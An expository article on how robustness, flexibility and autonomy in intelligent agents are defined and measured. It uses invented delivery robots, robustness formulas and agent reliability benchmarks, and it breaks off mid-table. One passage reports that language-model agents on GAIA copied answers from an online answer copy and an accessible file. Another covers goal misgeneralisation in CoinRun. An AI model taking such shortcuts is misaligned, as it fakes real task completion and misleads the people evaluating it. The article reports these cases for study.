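# Robustness, flexibility and autonomy in intelligent agents: definitions and relations

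## What has to be specified before an agent can be called robust, flexible or autonomous

In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it in a way that someone can judge against a goal. Delivery robots, space probes and programs that sort email are all examples. Researchers and engineers commonly call the better agents robust, flexible and autonomous. A robust agent keeps working when something disturbs it, a flexible one changes what it does when the situation changes, and an autonomous one acts without someone directing it. These everyday definitions are adequate until two people disagree about a particular machine, often because they have different jobs or disturbances in mind, or even different ideas of what counts as part of the machine.

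### Agents, environments, goals and boundaries

The environment is whatever lies outside the agent that it can sense or affect, such as a room, an office building, a file system or the internet. The agent senses its environment and picks an action, which changes the environment and therefore what the agent senses next. Wooldridge, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, calls the set of actions available to an agent its repertoire. He notes that actions have preconditions, so a robot can lift a table only if the table is light enough. He also notes that an action may not have its intended effect, because an agent influences its environment but does not control it. An agent must therefore be prepared to fail in all but the most trivial environments. How often it fails depends a good deal on the environment. A sliding-tile puzzle is fully visible, responds to each move in one guaranteed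 way and does not change while the agent deliberates, whereas an office corridor with people in it has none of these properties.

A goal is something the agent works towards. It can be a state of the world that the agent wants to bring about, but *Simplifying the Development of Intelligent Agents* (Winikoff, Padgham and Harland, 2001) points out that defining goals only in this way is too narrow. It leaves out maintenance goals, such as holding a cruising altitude, and avoidance goals, such as never moving the table while the robot is drilling. A task is a goal together with the conditions under which the agent has to pursue it, so delivering a parcel in a familiar building and delivering one in an unfamiliar building are two tasks with the same goal. Here, "function" means whatever an agent is supposed to maintain or achieve, whether that is a temperature, a success rate or a goal.

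The system boundary separates the agent from its environment, its tools and its makers. People rarely state it, though it can be unclear. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, describe Sumpy, a program that looked after a Unix file system. One component wandered through the directories, a second compressed files, a third made backups, and a fourth put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. Each component sensed and acted on its own. Sumpy can therefore be counted as one agent or four, and no further fact about the program would settle which count is right.

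Whether MYCIN, an early expert system for medical consultations, was situated in an environment depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, say it was not, because a user typed in the information and received the advice. That is right if the system is only the program, but a system made up of the program and the doctor does sense patients and treat them.

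Even with the boundary fixed, whether something is an agent can depend on where it is. In Franklin and Graesser's example, a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a place without light.

### How the three words entered the definitions

Computer scientists argued about the definition of an agent throughout the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey paper that shares its main title with the later textbook chapter, report a remark by Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses researchers on AI. They feared that "agent" would decay into a "noise" term if nobody discussed it. Their own proposal, which they call the weak notion of agency, lists four properties:

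- autonomy: the agent operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The earlier list of four properties includes neither "robust" nor "flexible". Jennings and colleagues added flexibility in 1998, when they adapted the earlier definition and described an agent as a system in an environment that is "capable of flexible autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives". By flexible they meant responsive, pro-active and social, so the new term covered three of the four older properties. Later summaries often confuse the two papers; IEEE's reference page *Intelligent agent*, for example, credits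 the flexible wording to 1995. Grouping the properties this way made flexibility what separates agents from ordinary automatic control. Jennings and colleagues grant that a thermostat or a nuclear reactor's control system is situated and autonomous, but they do not call either an agent because neither acts flexibly.

Wooldridge treats robustness less formally than flexibility and autonomy. He opens his chapter by saying that intelligent agents are those that must "operate robustly" in environments that change fast or unpredictably and where actions may well fail. His definition of an intelligent agent, a few pages later, requires flexible autonomous action but doesn't mention robustness.

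In 1996, Franklin and Graesser collected ten rival definitions of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook counted anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if taking input is sensing and giving output is acting, every program qualifies. José Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which excludes all software. The definition from SodaBot, a toolkit for building software agents, was based on dialogue and negotiation and had almost nothing in common with the definitions before it on the list. The FAQ for a mailing list on software agents deliberately gave no definition. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each author had written a definition to fit a few favourite examples, and they admitted to having done the same.

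Their own definition is deliberately broad. An autonomous agent is a system that is within and part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input and it stops after each run. Flexibility is only an optional property, defined as having actions that "are not scripted". This differs from the flexibility that Jennings and colleagues had in mind, because a program could respond promptly, take the initiative and communicate with other programs while following a script throughout.

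Autonomy can also mean different things. It can mean independence, which is acting without the direction or help of another party, or self-government, which is acting on goals or norms that come from the agent itself. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it. On their account it acts autonomously, because consulting George and obeying him is its own agenda, though they concede that it is a borderline case. It seems to fail the 1995 definition outright, since a human intervenes in everything it does. The agent arguably has a little self-government but plainly has no independence.

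Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an autonomous agent. Jennings and colleagues count it as autonomous but not as an agent. Wooldridge, one of those colleagues, counts it as an agent in his textbook chapter, but not an intelligent one. They all agree on how a thermostat works, so no experiment on thermostats could settle the dispute. That is a good reason to ask what someone commits to by calling a system "autonomous" or an "agent", rather than whether the label is correct.

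After thirty years, "agent" still has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers now describe and test agents. Most of these agents are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the language model itself direct its processes and its use of tools. A program that completes a user's task by following a fixed sequence of steps could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

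They define robustness as success under perturbations, which are changes in a system's inputs, parts or surroundings that could disturb its function. They distinguish it from reliability, which is consistent performance over time and repeated attempts. An agent can perform consistently on an undisturbed task but fail when something changes. Following Feng and colleagues (2025), they also distinguish autonomy from capability. How much an agent involves its user is a design decision, and a designer can make a very capable system ask permission for every step.

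### Four questions

Most of the definitions above leave out necessary limits. They require a timely response without specifying how fast, action without intervention without specifying in which matters, and robust operation in unpredictable environments without limiting the unpredictability. If they are read as having no limits, no system satisfies them, because something will always defeat a given machine. To classify actual systems, a definition must specify the system under discussion, the function it is supposed to maintain or achieve, the range of variation over which it must do so, and the measure of success.

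Wooldridge's thermostat is simple enough to illustrate each question. Its sensor gives one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK". It has two actions, heating on and heating off, and one rule that links each signal to an action. Wooldridge notes that if a door is open, the heating can come on and the room stay cold. As an invented example, suppose the target is 20 degrees. On a winter's day the room stays within one degree of it for 23 hours, but for the remaining hour somebody props the door open and the temperature falls to 14. Is the thermostat robust?

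The thermostat does well when measured by the share of time the room is near the target, which is 23 hours out of 24, or about 96%. It does badly when measured by the largest departure from the target, because a drop of six degrees leaves the room cold. Only the measure differs between these two assessments. Lassiter and Bent report the same disagreement between measures for software agents, using one score that averages success over all the perturbations in a test and another that counts only the worst result on each task.

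Under the stricter measure, whether the thermostat passes also depends on the range of conditions. It passes if the door stays shut and only the weather outside varies, say from five degrees of frost to a mild afternoon. It fails if doors are opened. It also fails if the boiler breaks or sunlight falls on the sensor, in new ways that could not be predicted from its behaviour with the door. A bare statement that a system "is robust" therefore gives little information, so Lassiter and Bent list separate tests for agents whose tools break down, agents whose data arrive in a new layout and agents that receive the same instruction in other words. Passing one of these tests does not show whether an agent will pass another.

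The function matters just as much. During the cold hour, the thermostat follows its rule by keeping the heating on while the room is too cold. The open door does not disturb the thermostat if its function is to send the right signal to the heater, but the thermostat fails if its function is to keep the room at 20 degrees.

The last thing to specify is what the system includes. The thermostat and the heater cannot shut an open door, but a system that also includes the residents may well recover within minutes, when someone feels the draught. Moving the boundary also changes what counts as a disturbance. If the residents are part of the system, an open door is something the system has done to itself rather than something that happened to it. Similarly, for an agent built on a language model, one has to say whether the system is the model alone or the model together with its harness, the software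 that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

To call an agent flexible or autonomous, we have to answer the same four questions, with small adjustments. For flexibility, the range is the set of situations or tasks the agent has to switch between. The thermostat responds appropriately to a cold room and a warm one, but not to a heatwave, because it has no way to cool a room. Winikoff and colleagues point out the limiting case, in which an agent with a single goal and a single means of reaching it is a conventional program, with no scope for flexible behaviour. The measure might be success after the change, or the time, data, energy or outside help the agent needs before it can perform a new task.

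To call an agent autonomous, one must also specify whom it is independent of and in what matter. A thermostat controls when the heater runs without help, but the resident decides how warm the room should be. One possible measure of autonomy is how often a person has to intervene. Lassiter and Bent list this intervention rate, though they classify it as a safety measure. It would show how independently the agent operates, but not whose goals it serves.

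### Two delivery robots

Thermostats do too few things to test the harder definitions, so the running example is a pair of delivery robots, A and B, which carry parcels from a mail room to desks in an office building. A depends on a map that engineers make for it, while B can explore a building by itself. The success rate is the share of parcels that reach the right desk. The robots and all the figures are invented.

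| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, ordinary day | 95% | 80% |
| Success rate, wet floor | 90% | 78% |
| Success rate, blocked corridor | 40% | 75% |
| Success rate, new building, on arrival | 10% | 60% |
| Recovery in the new building | only after engineers spend 20 hours re-mapping it | reaches 78% after two hours of its own exploration |
| Calls for a person, per 100 deliveries on ordinary days | 1 | 12 |

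Robot A does better than robot B on ordinary days and on wet floors. B does better when a corridor is blocked, and much better in a new building. But B also asks people for help more often on ordinary days, the only days for which requests were counted. The figures don't show how many of those requests were made during deliveries that succeeded.

The table reflects a choice on each of the four questions. The function is delivering the parcel to the right desk, regardless of speed or collisions with people. The range is four conditions, which don't include a flat battery or a colleague moving the desks. The measure is the success rate in each condition. The system is each robot and its own software, excluding the engineers. A company that buys A with a maintenance contract might reasonably include the engineers in the system, and the 20 hours of re-mapping would then be something the system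 does for itself.

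## Robustness: keeping a function under disturbance

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) try to define robustness for machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They say that researchers in the field either give the word a narrow technical meaning or leave it undefined, and that it is missing from the indexes of three influential textbooks. A survey of the field, *A.I. Robustness* (2022), also calls the notion "ill-defined".

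Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between something that should stay the same, which they call the target, and something that varies, which they call the modifier. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that matter, and the tolerance is the amount by which the target may change. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

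d(T, T(m)) ≤ α, for every m in D

Here T is the target as it stands, T(m) is the target after setting the modifier to m, D is the domain, d is a distance measure and α is the tolerance. The target, domain and tolerance roughly match the function, range and measure of success needed for the thermostat example. Users of the definition still have to specify the system's boundary.

For the delivery robots, the target is the success rate, starting from its value on an ordinary day, and the modifier is the state of the building. The domain contains a wet floor and a blocked corridor, and the tolerance is a drop of five percentage points. Robot B loses two points on a wet floor and five in a blocked corridor, so it is robust. Robot A loses five points on a wet floor and 55 in a blocked corridor, so it is robust only if the domain is limited to wet floors. With a tolerance of four points, B is robust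 only to wet floors and A to neither disturbance. Freiesleben and Grote hold that the right tolerance depends on how a system is used. They would allow a much smaller drop for a program that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The relation between modifier and target is causal. T(m) describes what would happen to the target if somebody changed the modifier, so a robot can be robust to wet floors even in a building where the floors never get wet. Freiesleben and Grote regard robustness as trivial where the modifier has no influence on the target. Repainting the ceiling, for example, has no effect on either robot's deliveries.

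Because a distance has no direction, the formula counts improvements as well as losses. This suits a thermostat, since a room can be too warm or too cold, but it is odd for a success rate. If empty corridors at the weekend raised B's success rate from 80% to 90%, the change would exceed the tolerance and B would no longer count as robust. For success rates, it makes more sense to count only losses.

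### Disturbances, and ways of withstanding them

Researchers call a disturbance natural if nobody intends it. Freiesleben and Grote describe a program that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during its training, but in clinics in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of the lighting. A disturbance is adversarial if somebody chooses it to make the system fail, for example by putting a coloured patch in a street scene to disable the vision of a self-driving car. A system can also cause a disturbance itself. When a lender uses a program to estimate which applicants will default, more privileged applicants may learn to game it, and after a few months other people face higher interest rates.

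Disturbances also differ in size, and size does not depend on intention. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) gives adversarial examples that range from a sticker on a stop sign to changes that no human eye can detect. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) covers small adversarial changes and larger shifts in the data with one set of definitions. In the office, an adversary could make a small change, such as altering a few dots on a door label so that a robot misreads it, or a large one, such as piling furniture outside the mail room.

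The size of a disturbance has to be measured independently of the system's performance. If it were measured by the damage done, every system would be robust to small disturbances by definition. An independent measure may not match how difficult the disturbance is for the system. For example, water on every floor of the building lowers A's performance by five points, while one trolley in the wrong corridor lowers it by 55.

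We can use past records to estimate how often natural disturbances occur. Records are a poor guide to what an opponent will do, because an opponent looks for the weak point. Someone who wants to stop A's deliveries may block a corridor even if blocked corridors have been rare.

Robustness can also be passive, when the system stays as it is, or active, when it reconfigures itself. Thick walls keep a house warm passively, whereas a thermostat does so actively by switching on the heater. Suppose B drives as usual on a wet floor because its tyres grip, but gets past a blocked corridor by planning another route. The success rates of 78% and 75% don't show this difference. It matters because the tyres work immediately, up to the limit of their grip, and B doesn't need to detect the water. Planning another route works only if B notices the obstacle, has another route available and can tolerate the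 delay.

Active robustness keeps one thing constant by letting another vary. B keeps making deliveries because it changes its route. An observer who defined robustness as keeping the same route would have to rate B as less robust than a machine that always takes the same corridor.

Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish testing a fixed system from improving it. Engineers who re-map a building for A are improving A, so their 20 hours of work count toward its adaptation cost and don't change how robust it was on arrival.

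### Worst case, average and ratio

Several formulas turn such comparisons into a single number. Write f(p) for a robot's success rate under disturbance p and f(0) for its success rate on an ordinary day. The strictest measure takes the lowest success rate over a set of disturbances P:

worst case = the minimum of f(p) over all p in P

For A this is the lower of 90% and 40%, and for B the lower of 78% and 75%, so B scores higher, at 75% to A's 40%. Machine learning theorists usually express the same idea in terms of errors. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* changes the ordinary theory only by replacing the ordinary error with the maximum error over a pre-defined set of neighbouring perturbations.

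Worst-case performance is a suitable measure for adversarial disturbances, because an opponent will look for the worst case. However, it doesn't reflect performance under the other disturbances, so A would still score 40% if its success on wet floors fell from 90% to 41%. It also depends heavily on which disturbances are included. Adding a new building lowers the scores to 10% and 60%, and adding a flat battery lowers both to zero, so the measure no longer distinguishes the robots.

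If somebody knows how often each disturbance occurs, an average uses more of the information. Suppose that 80% of the disturbances are wet floors and 20% are blocked corridors. Writing ψ(p) for these probabilities, one multiplies each success rate by its probability and adds the results:

expected success = Σ ψ(p) · f(p)

A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80.0%, and B scores 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 75 = 77.4%. A now scores higher, but this depends on the estimated frequencies. If blocked corridors made up more than about 26% of the disturbances, B would score higher. The average also doesn't show that A's failures are clustered in times when most parcels go astray. This may matter to a company that can tolerate a few late parcels every day but not a morning with hardly any post.

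Neither measure compares a robot with its own normal performance. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed one that does in 2007. As *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* sets it out, robustness is the property that lets a system maintain a capability against internal and external perturbations, and its measure is:

R = ∫ ψ(p) · D(p) dp

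D(p) is an evaluation function, which gives the extent to which the system keeps its capability under perturbation p. The integral weights each value by the probability of that perturbation and adds them up, and with only two disturbances it becomes a sum of two terms. Where the system keeps its function at least partly, *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* explains, Kitano expresses the evaluation function relative to the undisturbed state. For the robots, that makes D(p) equal to f(p)/f(0):

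- Robot A: 0.8 × (90/95) + 0.2 × (40/95) ≈ 0.84
- Robot B: 0.8 × (78/80) + 0.2 × (75/80) ≈ 0.97

B scores higher, and would do so whatever the probabilities were. Each score is the robot's expected success rate divided by its success rate on an ordinary day, which gives 80.0/95 for A and 77.4/80 for B. A delivers more parcels than B under disturbance but scores lower because it is better on ordinary days.

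Kitano's definition treats perturbations that eliminate the function separately, since a measurement alone may not reveal the loss. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* gives the example of an organism that can no longer control its temperature and takes on that of its surroundings. A thermometer might still show a normal value. Similarly, a house with a broken boiler may be at 20 degrees on a mild afternoon, and only someone who knows about the boiler can tell that the heating has failed.

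A simpler ratio is common in tests of software agents. Take accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly, measure it with and without the disturbance, divide, and replace any result above 1 by 1:

R = min(accuracy under disturbance / baseline accuracy, 1)

The cap stops a lucky gain under one disturbance from offsetting a loss under another. This formula gives A 0.95 for wet floors and 0.42 for the blocked corridor, and gives B 0.98 and 0.94. Averaging the two scores gives A 0.68 and B 0.96, but this assumes that blocked corridors are as common as wet floors.

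| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 40% | 75% |
| Expected success (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| Relative performance (same weights) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Capped ratio, plain average | 0.68 | 0.96 |

A ratio can be high because the baseline is low. A third robot that delivered one parcel in ten, whatever the state of the building, would score 1.00 on both ratios. A robot's score can also rise when its performance on ordinary days falls. If a faulty software update cut A's success on ordinary days from 95% to 80% and changed nothing else, A's relative performance would rise from 0.84 to 1.00, although it would deliver fewer parcels. The cap reduces this distortion but does not remove it, since A's ratio for the blocked corridor would still rise from 0.42 to 0.50.

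All of these measures start from success rates. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that judging robustness by task performance in this way lacks a theoretical justification. One practical difficulty is that B might reach different desks on dry and wet floors even though its success rate barely changes. A colleague whose parcels never arrive when the floors are wet would not call it robust. Detecting this would require treating each delivery as a separate target. Freiesleben and Grote allow for this by listing a model's individual predictions as a possible target alongside its overall performance.

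A ratio can help an engineer see how a disturbance affects one machine, but it is a poor basis for choosing between machines unless the success rates used to calculate it are reported too.

### Language-model agents under disturbance

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the capped ratio to agents built from 15 language models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Unlike Lassiter and Bent, who separate robustness from reliability, Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are consistency (getting the same result on repeated attempts), predictability (how well an agent can predict its own failures) and safety (how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows). Twelve metrics cover the four parts, and three of them measure robustness.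 The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The paper reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

They ran the agents on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. GAIA contributed 165 questions that call for web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench they took simulated conversations with airline customers, in which an agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

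- Faults: calls to tools failed with a probability of 20%, most often through timeouts and server errors.
- Changes in the environment: the same information came in another format, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- Changes in the prompt, the instruction to the agent: another language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept its meaning.

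None of these is adversarial, and the study leaves attacks out.

The Princeton team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports combined scores for the two benchmarks. They range from 0.81 to 1.00 for faults, from 0.82 to 1.00 for changes in the environment and from 0.76 to 0.96 for rewritten prompts. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for faults and nine for changes in the environment, but only two for rewritten prompts. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with genuine technical failures but have trouble with the wording of a request.

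The way Rabanser and colleagues injected faults may explain some of the contrast. In their published pseudocode, the harness that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases. If the experiments followed this procedure, a lasting fault reached the agent in only about 2% of its calls, because the retries resolved the other faults. A high score would then reflect the model and the harness together more than the model's own ability to recover. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their changes to the environment cover only a small part of what agents meet in use, where the structure of a whole database may change.

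The effect of rewriting a prompt also depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid sequences of actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. When an agent can search the whole web, a misreading may lead it to run a different search and base later steps on that search. A model's robustness to wording in a customer service test is therefore weak evidence about its robustness in open-ended research.

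The results also show that an agent with low baseline accuracy can have a high robustness ratio. On the tracker, an agent with 27.9% accuracy has an overall robustness score of 0.95, while one with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.94. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a baseline accuracy of 60.3% and scores of 1.00 for faults, 0.89 for the environment and 0.87 for prompts. In an earlier edition of the results, Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 42.3% accuracy and corresponding scores of 0.81, 1.00 and 0.74. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the better environment score, but GPT-5.2 still completes about 54% of the tasks when formats are altered, more than Haiku completes with nothing altered. Because scores are capped at 1.00, Haiku's environment score could mean that the new formats left its accuracy unchanged or raised it. The scores are also less precise than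 their decimals suggest, because GPT-5.2's loss of about six points amounts to fewer than two of the 26 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where, according to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

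This finding needs careful interpretation for robustness. The least accurate agent on the tracker has a robustness score of 0.92, and the most accurate has 0.97. A score that starts so close to its maximum cannot raise an average much, however much agents improve. Low baselines may also have raised the scores of the older, weaker models, hiding some of the progress since. Rabanser and colleagues list robustness on GAIA among the exceptions to the general pattern of marginal gains. The case for slow progress is stronger for consistency, where the same two agents score 0.72 and 0.77 and have plenty of room to improve. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might give different results.

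### Keeping the skill but not the goal

The measures so far assume that the agent is trying to do what its makers intended and that a disturbance makes it do so less well. But an agent can also keep all its skill under a disturbance and use it for something its makers did not intend. A simpler version of this problem occurs in image classifiers. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, mentions a model that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. It does well when the cows stand in fields, and its success there does not show whether it has learned to recognise cows or grass.

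Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a numerical reward when it does well. The agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then put it in random places that the character could reach.

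The agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end of the level, but it missed the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had required the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the goal the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent outside its training conditions competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

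In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the experiment has one modifier, the position of the coin, and two possible targets. Reaching the end of the level is robust to the change, and collecting the coin isn't. Counting the coins collected would reveal the failure but not distinguish this agent from one that falls into the first pit. The difference matters in practice. A delivery robot that gets stuck when somebody moves a desk leaves its parcel in the corridor, where people will find it, whereas one that has learned to drive to the desk's old position will still get there and hand the parcel to whoever now sits there.

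Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents and found that the more often they placed the coin randomly during training, the less often the agents ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level, so the training did not need to cover every position. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent only with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it continue learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards. The researchers report that it learned to pursue the coin, but they were assessing their own method.

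These remedies are easier to apply in a game than elsewhere, because the experimenters knew which two goals their training had confused. Designers who don't suspect a confusion won't know what to vary. The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the agent has a goal at all. It may represent the end of the level as something to reach, or it may just have a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles. Both accounts predict the failure, but they would differ in other tests, such as levels where the path to the end temporarily leads back to the left.

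In 2026, the Princeton team found a related problem with language-model agents. While checking its harness, the team found many cases in which an agent went straight to a known online copy of GAIA's answers instead of working out the question. It also found the correct answers in a file that the agent could open. Nobody showed that training had instilled one goal in place of another, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and colleagues define it. But an accuracy score does not distinguish research from copying, and an agent that copies can stay accurate on a reworded question. The team closed these routes before publishing its final results. Rabanser and colleagues still warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals that its user never intended.

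### What the EU AI Act requires

Robustness is also a legal term. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article as assigning unintentional disturbances to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. The same event can therefore fall under either heading. If a cleaner leaves a trolley in the corridor and robot A cannot get past it, the failure is a matter of robustness. If a rival firm puts the trolley there to stop the deliveries, the same failure is a matter of cybersecurity, even though the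 robot's sensors would record no difference.

Other papers interpret the robustness requirement differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies it to deliberate attempts by users or third parties to get round a system's safeguards, though it also recognises non-adversarial robustness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes resistance to manipulation and adds safe recovery from failure, which extends the requirement to active robustness. The methods it lists include stress testing with extreme loads, monitoring for gradual changes in the data, and deliberately injecting faults under realistic conditions. A provider acting in good faith could therefore run quite different tests depending on which interpretation it follows.

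The standard a system must meet is also unclear. Nolte and colleagues object that the article leaves important terms undefined and that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" set different standards. An office delivery robot would probably not count as high-risk, but A and B illustrate why the difference matters. A's maker could argue that 40% in a blocked corridor is appropriate, since most disturbances are wet floors and A handles those well. It could hardly argue that 40% is as resilient as possible when B manages 75% in the same corridor, unless "possible" takes into account cost or the parcels B loses on ordinary days.

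*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) attributes part of the vagueness to the Act's purpose. A law covering every kind of AI system cannot give figures for each, so it relies on technical standards to supply them. But the paper considers it very uncertain how detailed those standards will be, and calls both the definition of robustness and the provisions around it "insufficiently specified".

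## Behavioural flexibility: changing what one does when the task changes

Behavioural flexibility means appropriately changing what one does when the task or situation changes. Robot B shows it by taking a detour round a blocked corridor, which also keeps its success rate robust. People use the term for at least four abilities, and an agent can have one without the others.

### Four abilities with one name

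An agent can be flexible in the sense that it has many responses. The Cogsweb Project's *Flexibility*, a short text on what makes something intelligent, describes flexibility as the breadth and variety of the goals, problems, plans and actions an individual can cope with. A delivery robot that can open doors and call lifts is more flexible in this sense than one that only drives, even if it uses these skills at the wrong moment.

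Switching between known responses is a separate ability. If robot A stores maps of two buildings, it has to load the right one when it enters either building. A robot with fifty maps and no way to tell which building it is in has a large repertoire but cannot switch.

An agent can also learn new responses. B does this when it explores a building without a map, but A can't, however quickly it switches between the maps that engineers have made for it.

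Lastly, an agent can find a new way to reach an old goal, as B does when it plans a detour. B may have driven down each of those corridors before, in which case only the combination is new. The Cogsweb text also includes this ability, which it describes as dealing with new situations by using old resources "combined and transformed in new ways".

*The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) lists the established terms that factory engineers use to distinguish similar abilities. Production flexibility is the diversity of parts that a factory can make without major equipment changes, and product flexibility is the ease of adding new parts to that range. Machine flexibility includes how easily workers can change a machine's set-up. Routing flexibility is the number of routes through the factory that lead to the same product, and Mayer and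 colleagues class it with robustness because the task does not vary.

Behaviour can vary without being flexible. Suppose that two corridors lead to the mail room and that on any given trip one of them is blocked, each about half the time. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction gets through on half its trips, while a robot that looks first gets through every time. Both use the two corridors equally, so a record of the routes alone would show the same amount of variation, but only the second robot's choices depend on where the obstacle is.

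Besides depending on the situation, the change in behaviour has to serve the function. A robot that looked and then always drove towards the obstacle would respond to the situation as consistently as one that avoided it, but it would not be flexible. Variation can help an agent learn, because it cannot discover a better response without trying one, but the flexibility lies in how the agent then uses what it discovers.

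### The cost of changing tasks

Mayer and colleagues define a system's flexibility as its ability to adapt easily from one task to a related one and to cope with a diversity of tasks. Their formalism, which they intend for factories and living things as well as for learning programs, expresses both abilities through costs. It starts from a task context:

W = (T, Q)

T is a set of tasks, and Q is a probability distribution that describes which tasks the system is likely to meet, and in what order. Mayer and colleagues add a performance measure to the goal and conditions that make up a task. If throws that touch the rim no longer count, for example, throwing a ball into a basket becomes a new task, which may need extra practice. For simplicity, they treat performance as binary, so a system either does a task sufficiently well or doesn't.

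At any time the system is in some configuration, such as the setting of a machine, the program in a computer or the weights in a neural network. If it already knows a suitable configuration for each of two tasks, moving from one to the other costs only the time, energy or work of the change itself. This is the reconfiguration cost. Where several configurations would do, Mayer and colleagues take the cheapest change. They define average reconfigurability as the negative of the expected cost, so that a higher number means more flexibility:

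ρ = −E[reconfiguration cost from t₁ to t₂]

Here t₁ and t₂ are tasks drawn independently from Q. A worst-case version uses the most demanding pair of tasks instead of the average.

If the system does not know a suitable configuration, it must find one by reasoning or by trial and error. The adaptation cost is the cost of this search plus the cost of the reconfiguration. It depends on the tasks the system has already performed, which Mayer and colleagues call its task history. Adaptability after a history of n tasks, written Hₙ, is again the negative of an expected cost:

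αₙ = −E[adaptation cost of a new task t, given Hₙ]

Reconfigurability is an upper bound on adaptability because a system that has to find a configuration must then also adopt it. Suppose a robot takes one minute to load a stored map. B's two hours in the new building then consist of 119 minutes of exploration and one minute of loading. B might explore faster with experience of many offices, but even a robot that recognised every building at the door, and so had no need to explore, would still need a minute to load the map.

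Mayer and colleagues expect adaptability to approach reconfigurability as the history grows, provided the system can learn the whole structure of the task context. But they note that experience of unrelated tasks can make the search worse than random. For example, a robot that had worked only in buildings with the lifts in the middle might waste its first hour in a building with the lifts at one end.

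### The new building

To apply these definitions to the robots, we have to choose a success rate that counts as performing the task. Assume also that re-mapping restores A to its ordinary 95%. The adaptation costs are then:

| Success rate required | A alone | A with its engineers | B |
|---|---|---|---|
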